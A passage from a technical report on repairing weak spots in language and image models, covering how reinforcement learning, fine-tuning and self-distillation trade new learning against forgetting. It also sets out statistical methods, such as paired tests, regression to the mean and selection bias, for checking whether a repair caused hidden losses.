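Reinforcement learning caused far less forgetting than fine-tuning in all six rows, but the model also learned less in three of them, including both instruction-following rows.

When Chen and colleagues removed the penalty on drift that reinforcement learning often includes, the balance between learning and forgetting hardly changed, except in Llama models trained on instruction-following. The result depended instead on how recently the models had generated the answers they trained on. Models that trained on their own correct answers still forgot badly if they had generated all of them before training began. They forgot little or nothing when they generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data, which takes much less computation than generating them at every step.

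Chen and colleagues explain this by picturing the model's outputs as two bell curves, one for old abilities and one near the new task. Imitation requires the model to cover the target answers even where it currently gives them almost no probability, and some of the probability it needs comes from the old curve. Reinforcement learning only strengthens answers the model already gives sometimes, so the nearby curve moves and the old one stays. In their simulation, the model lost 0.12 of its overlap with the old curve under imitation and almost none under reinforcement learning. With a single curve the result was reversed, and reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the new task was far from both curves. Reinforcement learning may therefore protect old abilities less when a repair requires behaviour very unlike the model's own.

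Reinforcement learning needs a checker, which many repairs lack. Shenfeld and colleagues get around this by using the same model in two roles. The teacher sees the question $x$ together with an example answer $c$, and the student sees only the question. The student writes an answer, and training brings its probabilities closer to the teacher's by lowering

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x, c)\big)$$

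In practice, the teacher's parameters are a slowly updated average of the student's. The reverse order of the two distributions worked best. The teacher stays close to the original model. On a tool-use task, its divergence from the original was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned directly on the examples.

The table gives accuracy on the new task, followed by the average on the six general tests.

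| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Chemistry | Tool use | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 / 65.5 | 42.9 / 65.5 | 30.1 / 65.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.2 / 53.4 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 35.5 / 60.2 |
| Fine-tuning, then restoring | 66.0 / 60.2 | 63.1 / 63.7 | 35.6 / 62.6 |
| Self-distillation | 70.2 / 64.5 | 70.6 / 65.4 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

With self-distillation, the model learned more and forgot much less on all three tasks, but the training still did some damage. After the chemistry training, its instruction-following score fell from 74.3 to 66.8, though gains in programming and pronouns offset most of that drop in the average.

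The method took about 2.5 times as much computing as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long. It did worse than fine-tuning on a model with 3 billion parameters, which was too weak to learn much from an example in its prompt, but beat it by four points at 7 billion parameters and seven at 14 billion. The student also picked up phrases such as "Based on the text" from the teacher, which had been given a text, and used them when it had none. Shenfeld and colleagues suppressed this by ignoring the first few tokens of each answer during training.

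Both studies support the idea that on-policy data reduces forgetting, but the size of the advantage depends on how the methods are compared. Shenfeld and colleagues chose the settings for each method by its score on the new task, so gentler fine-tuning might have caused less forgetting. Chen and colleagues did try a lower learning rate, which reduced forgetting, but the model learned less, even with more passes over the data. Neither study repaired a known weak spot, so a developer would still have to measure the side effects of an actual repair.

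### Why a capability check can miss a clear loss

A common check compares the repaired model with the original on a general test and looks at the uncertainty of both scores. In the study of automated researchers by Chen and colleagues, a method failed only if the repaired model's 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the original's. With 200 questions and an accuracy of 70%, that interval extends

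$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{200}} \approx 6.3 \text{ points}$$

to each side. The intervals separate only after a drop of about 12.7 points, or slightly more because the interval widens as accuracy nears 50%. This is stricter than it needs to be. Even a standard test that treats the two scores as independent would detect a drop of about 9 points.

Both models answer the same questions, so a better test compares them question by question. Suppose 30 questions go from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. Accuracy falls from 70% to 60%, and the check above passes the model. McNemar's test ignores the 160 questions on which nothing changed and asks whether the other 40 are too lopsided to be chance. With $b$ changes for the worse and $c$ for the better,

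$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}} = \frac{20}{\sqrt{40}} \approx 3.2$$

A value above about 2 usually counts as significant. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses an exact version of this test. If the repair did no harm on balance, each change is as likely to be for the better as for the worse, and the chance that 30 or more of 40 changes are for the worse is about 1 in 900.

The paired test can detect smaller losses when fewer answers change at random. With ten changes for the worse and none for the better, $z$ is again 3.2, although accuracy has fallen by only five points. Asking each question several times reduces the effect of random variation, which is another reason to do it.

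A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't rule out a loss. To do that, the developer has to decide how large a loss is acceptable and test enough questions to exclude anything larger. If a repair changes the result on 10% of the questions, with as many gains as losses, the developer needs about 1,550 questions for an 80% chance of excluding a two-point drop. Two hundred questions are too few to show that a repair preserved an ability to within two points.

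### Weak slices that recover by themselves

Chance can also make a useless repair look successful. If a model is truly 85% accurate on each of 100 slices, and each slice has 50 test cases, the standard error on each slice is about five points. The lowest of the 100 scores is typically 2.5 standard errors below the average, or near 72%. On 50 fresh cases from that slice, the model will score about 85%, a gain of 13 points without any retraining.

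Testing on the original 50 cases doesn't solve the problem if the developer has retrained the model from scratch. A new training run changes which cases the model gets wrong, so a slice that had unusually many errors by chance will probably have fewer next time. This could explain why the results for a few red-haired faces changed in SafeFix.

Real slices do differ, so a low score is usually part weakness and part bad luck. If the true accuracies vary with standard deviation $\tau$ and each measurement has standard error $s$, the best estimate for a slice that scored $a$, when the average is $m$, is

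$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}\,(a - m)$$

With $\tau$ and $s$ both at five points, a slice that measures 72% is probably nearer 78.5%, so about half its apparent weakness would disappear on fresh data.

The remedy is to test the original model on the fresh cases too and count only the difference between the two models' scores as the effect of the repair. A developer whose model has many weak slices could also repair a randomly chosen half of them and measure how much the other half improves.

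### The best of many attempts

The highest score among many attempts overstates, on average, how well that attempt works, which is why the audits were a fairer measure of the automated researchers' repairs than the benchmark scores were. A developer who tries several versions of a repair should likewise report results from a test that wasn't used to choose among them.

Selection can hide damage in the same way. Suppose 20 versions of a repair all lower the model's general ability by three points, and each measurement has a standard error of three points. The version that looks least harmful will, on average, appear to have gained 2.6 points. A developer who chooses the version with the smallest measured side effects therefore needs to measure them again on new questions.

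### An order for the tests

Because each test uses up data and some are expensive, it makes sense to start with those that could make the rest unnecessary. A careful repair might go through them like this:

1. Test the original model on fresh cases from the weak slice. If the weakness has gone, there is nothing to repair.
2. Set aside data for the final test, and write down how much loss is acceptable on each ability.
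3. Retrain, then run both models on the same fresh cases from the slice and compare them case by case.
4. Test different cases with the same cause. For an image classifier, measure each known shortcut separately, in case the repair strengthened one of the others.
5. Test harmless cases that resemble the failure, such as safe questions with alarming words, to find over-refusal.
6. Compare the models on ordinary abilities one at a time, starting with instruction-following, with enough questions to exclude an unacceptable loss.
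7. Ask open questions on unrelated subjects, or run an audit over several turns, to look for broad changes in behaviour.
8. Choose a version, run the final test once on the data set aside in step 2, and report that result even if an earlier one was better.
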